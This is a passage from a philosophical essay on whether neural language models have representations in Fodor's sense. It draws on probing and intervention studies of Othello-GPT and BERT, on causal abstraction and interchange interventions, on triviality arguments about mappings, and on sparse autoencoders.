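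To illustrate the test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Suppose the proposed explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To check, we would shift the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the explanation gains support. Swapping in activations from a different sentence would be a weaker test, since we would have to assume that BERT had represented the other sentence correctly.

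Yetman leaves out the third condition because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a list meant for diagnosing representations can do without it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about probes for truth, calls the condition redundant for its purposes. But the representational theory of mind requires states that can be wrong, and a state could carry information and affect behaviour without meeting that requirement. Even Harding's test is not enough by itself, because we have to know what a state represents before we can correct it. Harding avoids this issue by stipulating the task, so that a state is incorrect if it leads the network to treat an input as having a property that it lacks. Yetman objects to making representation relative to a task in this way but accepts it for Harding's practical purposes.

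### A network that knows only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, and a disc can change colour many times in a game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

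In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as D3 or C5, and had to predict the next one. Nobody told it the rules, that there was a board or how the squares were arranged. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorizing games does not explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The retrained model's error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

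They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, only modestly better than their lowest error of 26.7% on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, but about 26% wrong on the untrained network. The difference suggests that training the network had put something into the activations that the probe could not have supplied. But the probe may also have been computing the board state from simpler features.

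To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues took a partly played game and adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the altered board with the model's top *N* predictions, counting both wrong inclusions and omissions as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors, measured against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12.

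This is strong evidence of use, because the probe had learned only to report the contents of squares and had no information about which moves were legal. In a second set of a thousand cases, no legal game could have produced the altered boards, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could never have encountered these positions, so it can't have learned its responses by associating whole positions with moves. It must have combined the altered square with the rest of the board, which Fodor thought a system needs constituents to do.

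### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because of their labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", with "mine" meaning a disc that belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with about 75% for black and white.

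The labels matter so much because of simple arithmetic. Let *m* be 1 for a disc labelled "mine" and −1 for one labelled "yours", and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| Player to move (*t*) | Disc (*m*) | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black (1) | Mine (1) | Black |
| Black (1) | Yours (−1) | White |
| White (−1) | Mine (1) | White |
| White (−1) | Yours (−1) | Black |

A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* is 1, and a linear probe can't multiply its inputs. If its score, w₁*m* + w₂*t* + *b*, were positive for both black cases, adding the two scores would give 2*b*, so *b* would have to be positive. If the score were also negative for both white cases, adding those scores would show that *b* must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so the original non-linear probe was probably converting to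 colours itself.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) confirms that the linear black-and-white probe had found little. The paper calculates, as a baseline, how accurately one could predict the board from where players had placed discs, without working out which discs had since changed colour. The black-and-white probe's accuracy of 0.745 was below this baseline. The linear probe for mine and theirs scored 0.986, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

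Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to change the model's moves. Adding the probe's "mine" direction for a square to the activations at each layer made the model treat the opponent's disc there as belonging to the player to move. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction made the model treat an occupied square as empty, with an average of 0.02 errors.

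On any single turn, changing a disc from yours to mine is the same as changing its colour, so one such edit can't show which categories the model uses. "Mine" and "yours" are the better description because one direction works on both players' turns, whereas making a disc black would require pushing the activations one way on black's turns and the opposite way on white's. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that draw only on the current player's earlier moves, and others that draw only on the opponent's, so the distinction helps the model work out the board.

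Nanda and colleagues warn that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a model that calculates gravity and has a unit whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the more natural description may depend on the observer. The choice may matter little for distance, because a state that misrepresents one quantity also misrepresents the other. In Othello, the choice between describing discs by owner and by colour affects which states count as tokens of the same type. One simple state recurs whenever the player to move owns the disc on a given square, whatever its colour, but no equally simple state recurs whenever that disc is black.

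Even so, the researchers chose the words "mine" and "yours". Othello-GPT isn't on either side, since it predicts both players' moves. We could equally describe "my" discs as those that can close a trap, and "your" discs as those that the next move might capture. In this game the two descriptions always apply to the same discs, so the experiments show that the model uses a distinction but don't fully determine how we should describe it.

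### A board or a collection of local rules?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it with similar features. They consider this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier experiments. Their study shows that the result doesn't depend on one model, but the interventions are still better evidence that a model *uses* what it has learned about the board.

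The two-step account is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predicted moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in a game few squares are empty and most of them may be legal moves, so a shortcut could work. But the model still used the board, since interventions in the second half of the game reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

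Millière and Buckner report a more basic challenge, from research that describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics". On this view, the model works out the board using many rules that each cover a small area and sometimes conflict, rather than a single compact procedure. One rule might apply only when a player has just moved to a particular corner and certain discs lie next to it. The model adds up the rules' results, and the total is usually right.

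This challenge seems to concern how the model calculates the board, not whether it represents the board. In Fodor's terms, Othello-GPT's local rules can be the built-in program, like the chess program's early queen development, and its states for the 64 squares can be the data that a system must represent explicitly. Untidy rules can still produce states that later layers use. This reply does not cover a rule that goes straight from the list of moves to a legal move, because such a rule doesn't use the states for the squares. The late-game shortcuts may work this way.

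In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues used only a model's outputs to test whether it tracks the board. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after each of them. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on this test, but a version trained on championship games did badly, although it too usually predicted legal moves. Li and colleagues' probes had also been less accurate on the championship version, misclassifying at least 9.4% of squares. So a model can play mostly legal moves with a much poorer representation of the board.

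The championship version would also suit Harding's test of misrepresentation. Interventions so far have mostly put a wrong board into a model that had the right one, and the model then made moves that were illegal in the actual game. This shows that a wrong internal state can cause the kind of mistake we would expect from it. A stronger test would start with mistakes the model makes on its own, find a square that the probe reads wrongly, correct it in the model's internal state and see whether the move becomes legal. The version trained on random games makes too few mistakes to study easily, but the championship version's top prediction is illegal 5.17% of the time.

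It is also easier to say what would make a state incorrect in Othello-GPT than in Llama-2. The moves in a game completely determine the board, so the text cannot be wrong about it. The model was also trained to predict legal moves, which depend on the board, so its square states plausibly have the function of tracking the squares.

### Stimulating neurons

Neuroscientists draw the same distinction between what they can decode from a brain and what the brain uses. In their 2026 review, Baker and colleagues separate four properties of an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the creature's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the creature uses it. The retina carries useful information about which objects are in view, but not in a usable format, because the brain has to process the signals heavily before a simple decoder can extract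 the objects. When a rat runs a maze, we might easily decode the texture of the walls from its internal state, but the texture doesn't help the rat find the food.

Researchers commonly treat information as usable if a linear decoder can extract it, because they assume a later brain area could do the same in one step. Baker and colleagues point out that this is only an assumption. Single neurons can perform non-linear operations, and they receive input from only some of the neurons a decoder might use. Othello-GPT illustrates their more general point that information can be present in a format other than the one being tested. A linear decoder for black and white extracted little more than where discs had been placed, though the activations contained information about nearly the whole board.

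To show that a brain uses a signal, experimenters have to interfere with it. In the classic case, monkeys watch a field of moving dots and report which way most of them are going. Neurons in the middle temporal area, or MT, respond to particular directions of motion. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome found that electrically stimulating a group of these neurons made monkeys more likely to report the direction to which those neurons responded most strongly. This is the biological counterpart of adding a direction to Othello-GPT's activations, because in both cases the change in behaviour matches the content that researchers had assigned to the state.

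In 2016, Leor Katz and colleagues reported a result similar to the one for BERT's phrase boundaries. Neurons in another region, the lateral intraparietal area, closely track a monkey's upcoming decision. But temporarily silencing this area had no measurable effect on how well monkeys judged the motion, whereas silencing MT severely impaired them. Someone who relied on decoding alone might have wrongly concluded that the lateral intraparietal area mattered most.

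Interventions on brains are much cruder than those on artificial networks and usually affect many neurons at once. Baker and colleagues also note that these interventions do not fully determine what is being represented, as with the toad that snaps at flies.

Use is also not always the right test for representation. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorized the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. The stored pattern does little at first, but once the person learns the language, it helps them respond to what people say. BERT's information about phrase boundaries could be similar. With further training, the model might start using it, and the same pattern of activity would then meet a condition for representation that it had previously failed.

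## Which mappings from a network to an algorithm show a real causal role?

In the Othello experiments, changing one internal state changed the model's moves as we would expect from that state's supposed content. Fodor's theory describes thinking as a causal *sequence* of representations, so it also requires the states to cause one another in the right order. Researchers now express this requirement in terms of an algorithm, matching its steps to states of a network and checking whether the states affect one another as the steps do. The difficulty is deciding which matchings to allow.

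### Matching interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are the activity levels of its units, and an algorithm can also be a causal model.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Participants see two pairs of objects and judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. An obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match, then checks whether the two results agree. As a causal model, it has seven variables: A₁ to A₄ for the objects, B₁ and B₂ for the two pairs, and C for the answer. B₁, B₂ and C each equal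 1 if their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

Intervening on a causal model means fixing a variable at some value, regardless of what its rule would have given. In an *interchange intervention*, we run the system on a "base" input but fix some variables at the values they take for a "source" input, then compute everything downstream of them as usual.

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if some mapping makes matching interventions have matching effects. If τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's and ω translates interventions, then for every intervention *i*

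τ(Run(network under *i*)) = Run(algorithm under ω(*i*))

So we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A *constructive* abstraction does, by giving each variable its own group of units. This matters for tokening because a token has to be a particular state.

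Researchers try many interchange interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions where the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. This measure tests a weaker condition than constructive abstraction, according to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), because it uses only states that the network produces for some input.

### A network for same and different

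Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that constructively implements the three-step algorithm. It has four input units, two hidden layers of four units and one output unit. Each object is coded as 0 or 1. After the input layer, a unit's activity equals its weighted input, or 0 if that input is negative. If x₁ to x₄ are the activities of the input units, h₁ to h₄ those of the first hidden layer and g₁ to g₄ those of the second, then the weighted inputs are:

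- First hidden layer: x₁ − x₂ for unit 1, x₂ − x₁ for unit 2, x₃ − x₄ for unit 3 and x₄ − x₃ for unit 4
- Second hidden layer: (h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄) for unit 1, the reverse of this for unit 2, h₁ + h₂ for unit 3 and h₃ + h₄ for unit 4
- Output unit: g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no. The table follows two inputs through the network. In the last column, units 3 and 4 of the first hidden layer take their values from the source.

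| | Base: neither pair matches | Source: both pairs match | Base with units 3 and 4 from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| First hidden layer | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Second hidden layer | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Weighted input to the output unit | −1.98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Answer | Yes | Yes | No |

The network outputs "yes" for both inputs but "no" for the mixture. The algorithm requires this, because setting B₂ to "match" while the first pair still doesn't match should change the answer. Units 3 and 4 therefore jointly carry the information that the second pair matches, and they do so by having equal values. Neither unit carries it alone. For example, unit 3 is 0 both when the second pair is (0, 0) and when it is (0, 1).

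In the second hidden layer, unit 4 is 0 exactly when the second pair matches, so a probe could read B₂ from that unit without error. But if we copy only this unit from the source to the base, the weighted input to the output unit rises from −1.98 to −0.99 and the answer is still yes. The unit has some influence on the output, but it doesn't have the causal role of B₂.

### Rotating the axes

A network that learns the task is unlikely to be organized so neatly. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network with sixteen units in each hidden layer, giving it a random list of four numbers for each object. It solved the task perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. They then searched the first hidden layer for groups of units that could stand for B₁ and B₂. The best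 groups had an interchange accuracy of only 0.60, compared with about 0.50 for guessing.

Rotating the axes of the activation space gave much better results. The method, distributed alignment search, describes both activation vectors along new axes, swaps the values on some of those axes and converts the result back into activity levels. It learns the rotation by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. Accuracy was 1.00 with eight of the new axes for each variable and 0.88 with one axis each. Replacing the rotation with the closest assignment of whole units lowered accuracy to 0.73.

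A smaller network of theirs shows why rotation can make this difference. It computes "*p* and *q*" with two hidden units whose activities are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the activities sum to more than 1.8. The activities are (−0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1). Copying unit 1's value from the second case to the first gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false", although it should become "true" if unit 1 stood for *p*. If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate again, the activities become (0.60, 1.28), which sum to 1.88, and the output is "true".

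After a rotation, the vehicle is one component of a pattern over the whole layer, rather than a unit or a group of units. To change it, an experimenter has to adjust many units at once without changing the other components. Such a component seems acceptable as a token, because it occurs when the network runs undisturbed and later layers respond to it. These were also the best reasons for saying that the vector for Jack is present in a tensor product.

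We can also look inside such a component. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried to extract the first object's identity from the component for "the first pair is the same", and did no better than guessing (0.51). So that component encodes sameness without encoding what is the same. They got a different result with a version of BERT that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, as "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". One component seemed to encode the relation between the two words that differ, with an interchange accuracy of 1.00. But it split almost perfectly into one component for each word. Both words were encoded there, and nothing in that layer needed to represent the relation between them. The perfect interchange score therefore did not settle which representation the model was tokening.

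Other changes of variables are harder to accept. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that solves the same task with two inner variables. D₁ registers whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it. D₂ computes the answer from all four objects in a single step. We can still define B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, and under this definition the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. But to set B₁ to "no match", an experimenter has to rewrite D₂'s rule so that it computes whether the second pair differs. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the vehicle is then an operation on the circuit rather than a set of its states, and are willing to say that the circuit represents sameness indirectly.

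A defender of the representational theory should not say this. Tokening is an event, and a possible operation on the circuit is not an event that occurs when the circuit runs. In the undisturbed circuit, the four objects determine the answer in one step, and no intermediate state meaning "the first pair is the same" helps cause it.

### Every algorithm at once

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the definition becomes empty if it allows every reversible mapping of a layer's states. On that definition, a network that solves a task implements *every* algorithm for the task, provided that it meets some mild conditions:

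1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. Every layer has states that would lead to each possible output.
4. The algorithm fits into the network with its steps in the right order, leaving at least one unit free in each layer.

The second condition matters most. If no two inputs share a state, each state identifies its input. A complicated enough mapping can then compute, from the state, the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input, and put this value on an axis of its own. After an experimenter swaps the value, the mapping has to convert the result back into a network state. It can convert it into one that leads to the algorithm's answer, because the third condition guarantees that such a state exists.

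Another algorithm for the same-or-different task compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the results agree. For objects coded as 0 or 1, it gives the same answers as the original algorithm for all sixteen inputs, because both amount to checking whether the number of 1s is even. If we allow any mapping, a large enough network that loses no information about its input implements both algorithms.

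No mapping, however complicated, can find the other algorithm in the hand-built network, because the network's first hidden layer discards information that algorithm needs. That layer is (0, 0, 0, 0) for both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), although the first and third objects match only in the second input, and later layers cannot recover the difference. Large language models seem to discard very little information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, almost surely keeps different inputs distinct when its weights are random, if we ignore rounding.

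Their experiments show that gradient descent can find some of these mappings. On the same-or-different task, a flexible non-linear mapping reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. They also tested sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested identifies the order of the names and uses it to choose one. They found perfect mappings for the Pythia language models before any training, and near-perfect ones for small Pythia models that never learn the task. This goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. Since an untrained network is not working out who received the mango, the mapping must be doing so.

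However, contrived mappings are not always easy to learn. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, and even their flexible mapping scored only about 50% on it. They think a larger mapping would have succeeded.

### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988. He argued that any ordinary physical object passes through a series of distinct states, which we can pair one by one with the successive states of any computation. John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was implementing a word-processing program. If they were right, we would learn nothing about a brain by finding that it implements some computation.

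The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a pairing of this kind covers only what actually happened, and that a wall does not meet two further conditions for implementing a computation. First, the object must be one that would have gone through the right states if it had started differently. Second, a computation's states have several components, and each component needs its own part of the object, with the right causal relations among the parts.

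The mappings in Sutter and colleagues' theorem meet the counterfactual requirement because they correctly predict the result of every interchange intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument. In one respect it is weaker, since it applies only to networks that already solve the task, while the earlier argument applies even to a wall. But the theorem still makes it trivial to find a mapping for the steps between the question and the answer. This is a problem for the representational theory, which requires a fact about which representations occur there.

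Chalmers's demand for separate parts doesn't tell us which mappings show a real causal role either. If the parts have to be separate groups of units, the demand excludes both the contrived mappings and the trained network of Geiger, Wu and colleagues, where the best groups scored 0.60. If a part can be any axis in any transformed space, the theorem applies again. We need a rule that allows rotations but excludes lookup tables.

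### Restricting the mappings

The simplest rule is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. This rule makes sense because the next layer can pick out a linear component in one step, so a linear mapping attributes to the network only what it can use without extra machinery. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, keep their mappings linear because success with a non-linear one is weaker evidence.

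The evidence mostly supports the rule. Sutter and colleagues tested mappings on a Pythia model at different points in its training. An eight-layer non-linear mapping was nearly perfect from the start, while linear mappings improved roughly in step with the model and were nearly perfect only at the end. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that a rotation did not work on small networks with random weights.

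But the rule can also accept mappings it should reject. The same check began to succeed on random networks when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because such a large space contains a lot of accidental structure. Sutter and colleagues' linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the mappings had also learned some of the task. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues have shown that a swap can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway unrelated to the variable in question, though Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this may be an artefact of how one evaluates the swaps.

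The rule can also exclude too much. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a size, so the same symbol in different positions lay on the same line. No linear mapping separates the positions, yet the networks plainly used them. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. If that remains true, the rule is a reasonable working assumption for such models, but it is not part of the definition of a causal role.

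Another proposal is to allow only *natural* vehicles. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that experimental control alone can't justify this restriction, because someone who knew a contrived mapping could also use it to control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms. They conclude that a network mapped this way does implement the algorithm, but that saying so may explain very little.

I think proponents of the representational theory have a better reason to object to lookup-table mappings. The theory is about what causes the answer in an ordinary run, so the effect of an intervention has to come from the network. Under a lookup-table mapping, the experimenter's apparatus computes the algorithm's answer, finds a network state that produces it and installs that state. The network only turns the installed state into the answer. The more powerful probes were unreliable for the same reason,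 except that they did the extra computation when reading a state rather than writing one.

Content is unlikely to help us choose between mappings if we want to know whether a network has representations in the first place. Some philosophers would use it this way, counting only operations on meaningful states. But a functional-role theory derives a state's content from its causal role, so we would have to know the role before we could use the content. Causal and teleosemantic theories can assign content to a state only after we have identified the state. And Fodor held that symbols have their effects because of their form. If so, it should be possible to find their causal roles before knowing what they mean.

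### Answers to new questions

Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasize prediction most. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the three-step algorithm, they should also succeed with up and down arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. If they fail with the arrows, their inner state at best meant "same" only within a narrower range of things.

New inputs can also distinguish algorithms that agree on all the old ones. Suppose we add a third kind of object, coded as 2, and give the hand-built network (0, 1, 2, 2). The original algorithm returns "no" because only the second pair matches. The algorithm that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth returns "yes" because neither comparison finds a match. The network outputs 0.01, which means "no".

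Sutter and colleagues' mappings did badly on a test of this kind. They generalized to new sentences that used the familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained none of the names used in training. This is the result to expect from mappings that had memorized a table, since a mapping that had found how the model tracks who did what should also have worked with new names.

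Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that causal variables help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to judge whether an item's price lay between two bounds. The researchers located the components that act as the algorithm's variables, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. For each new question, they copied such a component into the model's processing of several older questions it had answered correctly. If the older answers changed as the algorithm required, they predicted that the new answer would be correct.

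The table compares this method, called counterfactual simulation, with three others. The score is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar currency format | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first words | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| A probe on the last word of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
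| A probe on the causal variables | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Probes were the best method until the format changed, when they lost most of their advantage over guessing, while counterfactual simulation lost little. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of ten such changes, which included new languages and added typing errors, and it improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Finding the right component was not enough, since a probe on it also did badly (third row). It helped to check that the component still performed its function when moved to another context, which is close to checking that two states are tokens of one type.

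The method is less useful when nobody knows the algorithm. On a multiple-choice test that mixes subjects such as law and algebra, it predicted whether the model's answers were correct no better than the model's confidence did under familiar conditions. Huang and colleagues also found that some components in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor predictors of correct answers, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. A component's failure to predict correct answers is therefore weak evidence that it has no causal role, though success at prediction is good evidence that it has one.

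No set of tests can rule out an exception on the next input. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online discussion, gives a short proof that if an algorithm fits a network on *n* inputs, there is another network that behaves identically on those inputs but doesn't fit the algorithm on the next one. The hand-built network has such an exception. It goes wrong when the difference between the numbers in one pair is more than 199 times the difference in the other. For (200, 0, 1, 0), it outputs 0.01, meaning no, but the correct answer is yes because neither pair matches.

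We could describe this as a mistake in carrying out the three-step algorithm, or we could write the exception into the algorithm, which would then fit the network perfectly and leave no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that this choice also affects representation, because a state can be wrong only relative to an algorithm that says what it should have been. Anyone who applies Harding's test for misrepresentation must therefore sometimes prefer a simple algorithm that fits imperfectly to a complicated one that fits exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard justify this preference mainly on the grounds that simple algorithms tend to predict more.

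### What the score leaves out

Most scores in real experiments are well above chance but imperfect, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer yes if two conditions both held or if a third did. At one point in the model, a component seemed to carry the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 0.78. That score alone doesn't establish that the component is a noisy representation of the answer.

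The researchers checked which pairs of inputs the swaps worked for. Swapping the component worked almost perfectly among inputs where the first two conditions did not both hold. The right answer for those inputs depends only on the third condition, so the component was tracking that condition. Its score as a representation of the answer was misleading. Each condition held half the time, so a component that carried only the third condition would still score about 0.81. The model had a fairly exact state, but its content was different from what the researchers had first assigned to it.

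Even a perfect score may not rule out other accounts of a network. Sutter and colleagues report that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Muratore and Mathis attribute this partly to the score, which depends only on the answer an algorithm gives after a swap, not on the steps it takes to reach that answer.

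They used this to design a method that doesn't require a full algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, it needs only a list of the possible answers and a rule for which answer should follow from a swap. It learns a component that produces those results, and it did about as well on a standard set of tests as methods that require a full algorithm. It also needs no answer key, because it uses the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. On science questions, the component it found followed the model's actual answers more closely than one trained on the correct answers did. This is useful for studying error, since a false representation would have to be a state that leads the model to a wrong answer. But the method finds only a single variable, not a sequence of them.

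To show that one representation causes another, an experimenter has to change the first and measure the effect on the second, as well as on the final output. Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange accuracy checks only outputs, so a mapping can score perfectly even if the intermediate steps don't behave as the algorithm says. Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, can score intermediate variables too. It passed every test on their ten simulated systems and could give a stable result after as few as 30 interventions. However, they built the mappings for those systems by hand, so they showed that the measure can check a proposed mapping but have not yet tested whether it can be used to choose among the many mappings a search would find.

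## Are the features found by sparse decomposition the network's own tokens?

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm that a researcher proposes. That works for comparing two pairs of objects, but nobody has an algorithm for most of what a language model does, or even a list of the variables it would need. Sparse decomposition is meant to find the variables without such a list. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers then infer what each direction stands for from the texts in which it is active. The representational theory could use these directions as its tokens if they belong to the network and are not just artifacts of the method.

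### More directions than units

The method relies on two hypotheses, one of which is the linear representation hypothesis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the view that an activation vector is a sum of directions, each of which encodes one concept. A later layer can compute how strongly a concept is present by taking a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The directions for "mine" in Othello-GPT fit this description.

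The other is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more concepts than it has units by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Suppose a layer of two units has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the dot product of its direction with the layer's vector.

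| Active features | Vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later units ignore negative totals, they read a single active feature perfectly and two at half strength each, but three cancel out. So superposition works only if few features are active at once, as Hinton and colleagues had found for their overlapping zones. A layer with thousands of units has room for many more directions that are nearly perpendicular, so any two interfere only slightly.

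The weak claim about such features is that some of the properties a network uses have their own directions. The strong claim is that features are all there is, so a complete list of them and their connections would describe everything the network does.

### What an autoencoder counts as active

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a larger one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as two steps:

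z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here *h* is the activation vector. The first step, the encoder, turns it into a list *z* of feature strengths, where σ is a function that makes most strengths 0 and none negative. The second step, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, to give ĥ, a reconstruction of *h*. The direction of feature *i* is column *i* of W_dec, and has length 1. In the standard version, training reduces the loss

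‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, the second penalizes the total strength of the features used, and λ sets the balance between them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on the language model Llama-3-8B. The vectors had 4,096 entries, and the dictionary had 131,072 directions, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

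Feature *i* is active when *z*ᵢ is greater than 0. In the simplest autoencoders, σ replaces negative numbers with 0, so the feature is active whenever *h* lies on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. This partly meets the tokening requirement, because the feature is a repeatable type with a definite boundary, and at each word of a text the network's state is on one side or the other.

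But the boundary belongs to the autoencoder. The language model contains no *z*ᵢ and worked the same way before anyone trained an autoencoder on it. A state with *z*ᵢ = 0.01 is almost the same as a state just outside the boundary, and the model's later layers may process the two in the same way. The boundary is even less natural in other designs. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to 0, so whether one feature is active depends on how strong the others are. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of words during training, so whether a feature is active at one word can depend on which other texts are in the batch, even though those texts can't affect whether a thought occurs in the system.

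A positive coefficient in a sparse decomposition is more like a probe reading than a tokened representation. It is evidence of a token only if later layers respond to what it measures.

### Three ways to write (2, 1)

The vector (2, 1) can be written as two of (1, 0) plus one of (0, 1), as one of (1, 1) plus one of (1, 0), or as one of (2, 1). Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that a vector is the sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways applies here too, but the autoencoder's loss determines which sum is used. Because directions have length 1, a feature along (1, 1) needs a strength of √2, or 1.41, to contribute (1, 1), and one along (2, 1) needs √5, or 2.24, to contribute (2, 1).

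| Directions of the features | Strengths | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 1.41 and 1 | 2.41 |
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 |

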